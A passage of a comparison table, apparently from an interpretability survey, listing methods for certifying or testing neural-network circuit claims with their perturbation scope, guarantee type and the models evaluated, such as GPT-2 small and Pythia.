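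| Interval for the average recovery (Asiaee) | Prompts and interventions from one source | Average, with 95% confidence | GPT-2 small |
| Tests of equivalence, independence and minimality (Shi and colleagues) | Prompts, and randomly added edges | Probabilistic; a pass is only a lack of evidence against the circuit | GPT-2 small |
| Certificates for claims about circuits (He and colleagues) | A finite number of interventions | Probabilistic | 7.6 billion parameters |
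| Limit on the effect of each missed node (Kramár and colleagues) | Prompt pairs and patched subsets | Average, with 90–99.9% confidence | Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Stable majority for each certified component (Anani and colleagues) | Up to $r$ examples in the dataset | Worst case over edits, with 99.9% confidence in the votes | GPT-2 small |
| Input robustness (Hadad and colleagues) | Every pixel, by up to ε | Worst case | Vision network with 72 filters |
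| Patching robustness (Hadad and colleagues) | Patch values from all images within ε | Worst case | Vision network with 72 filters |
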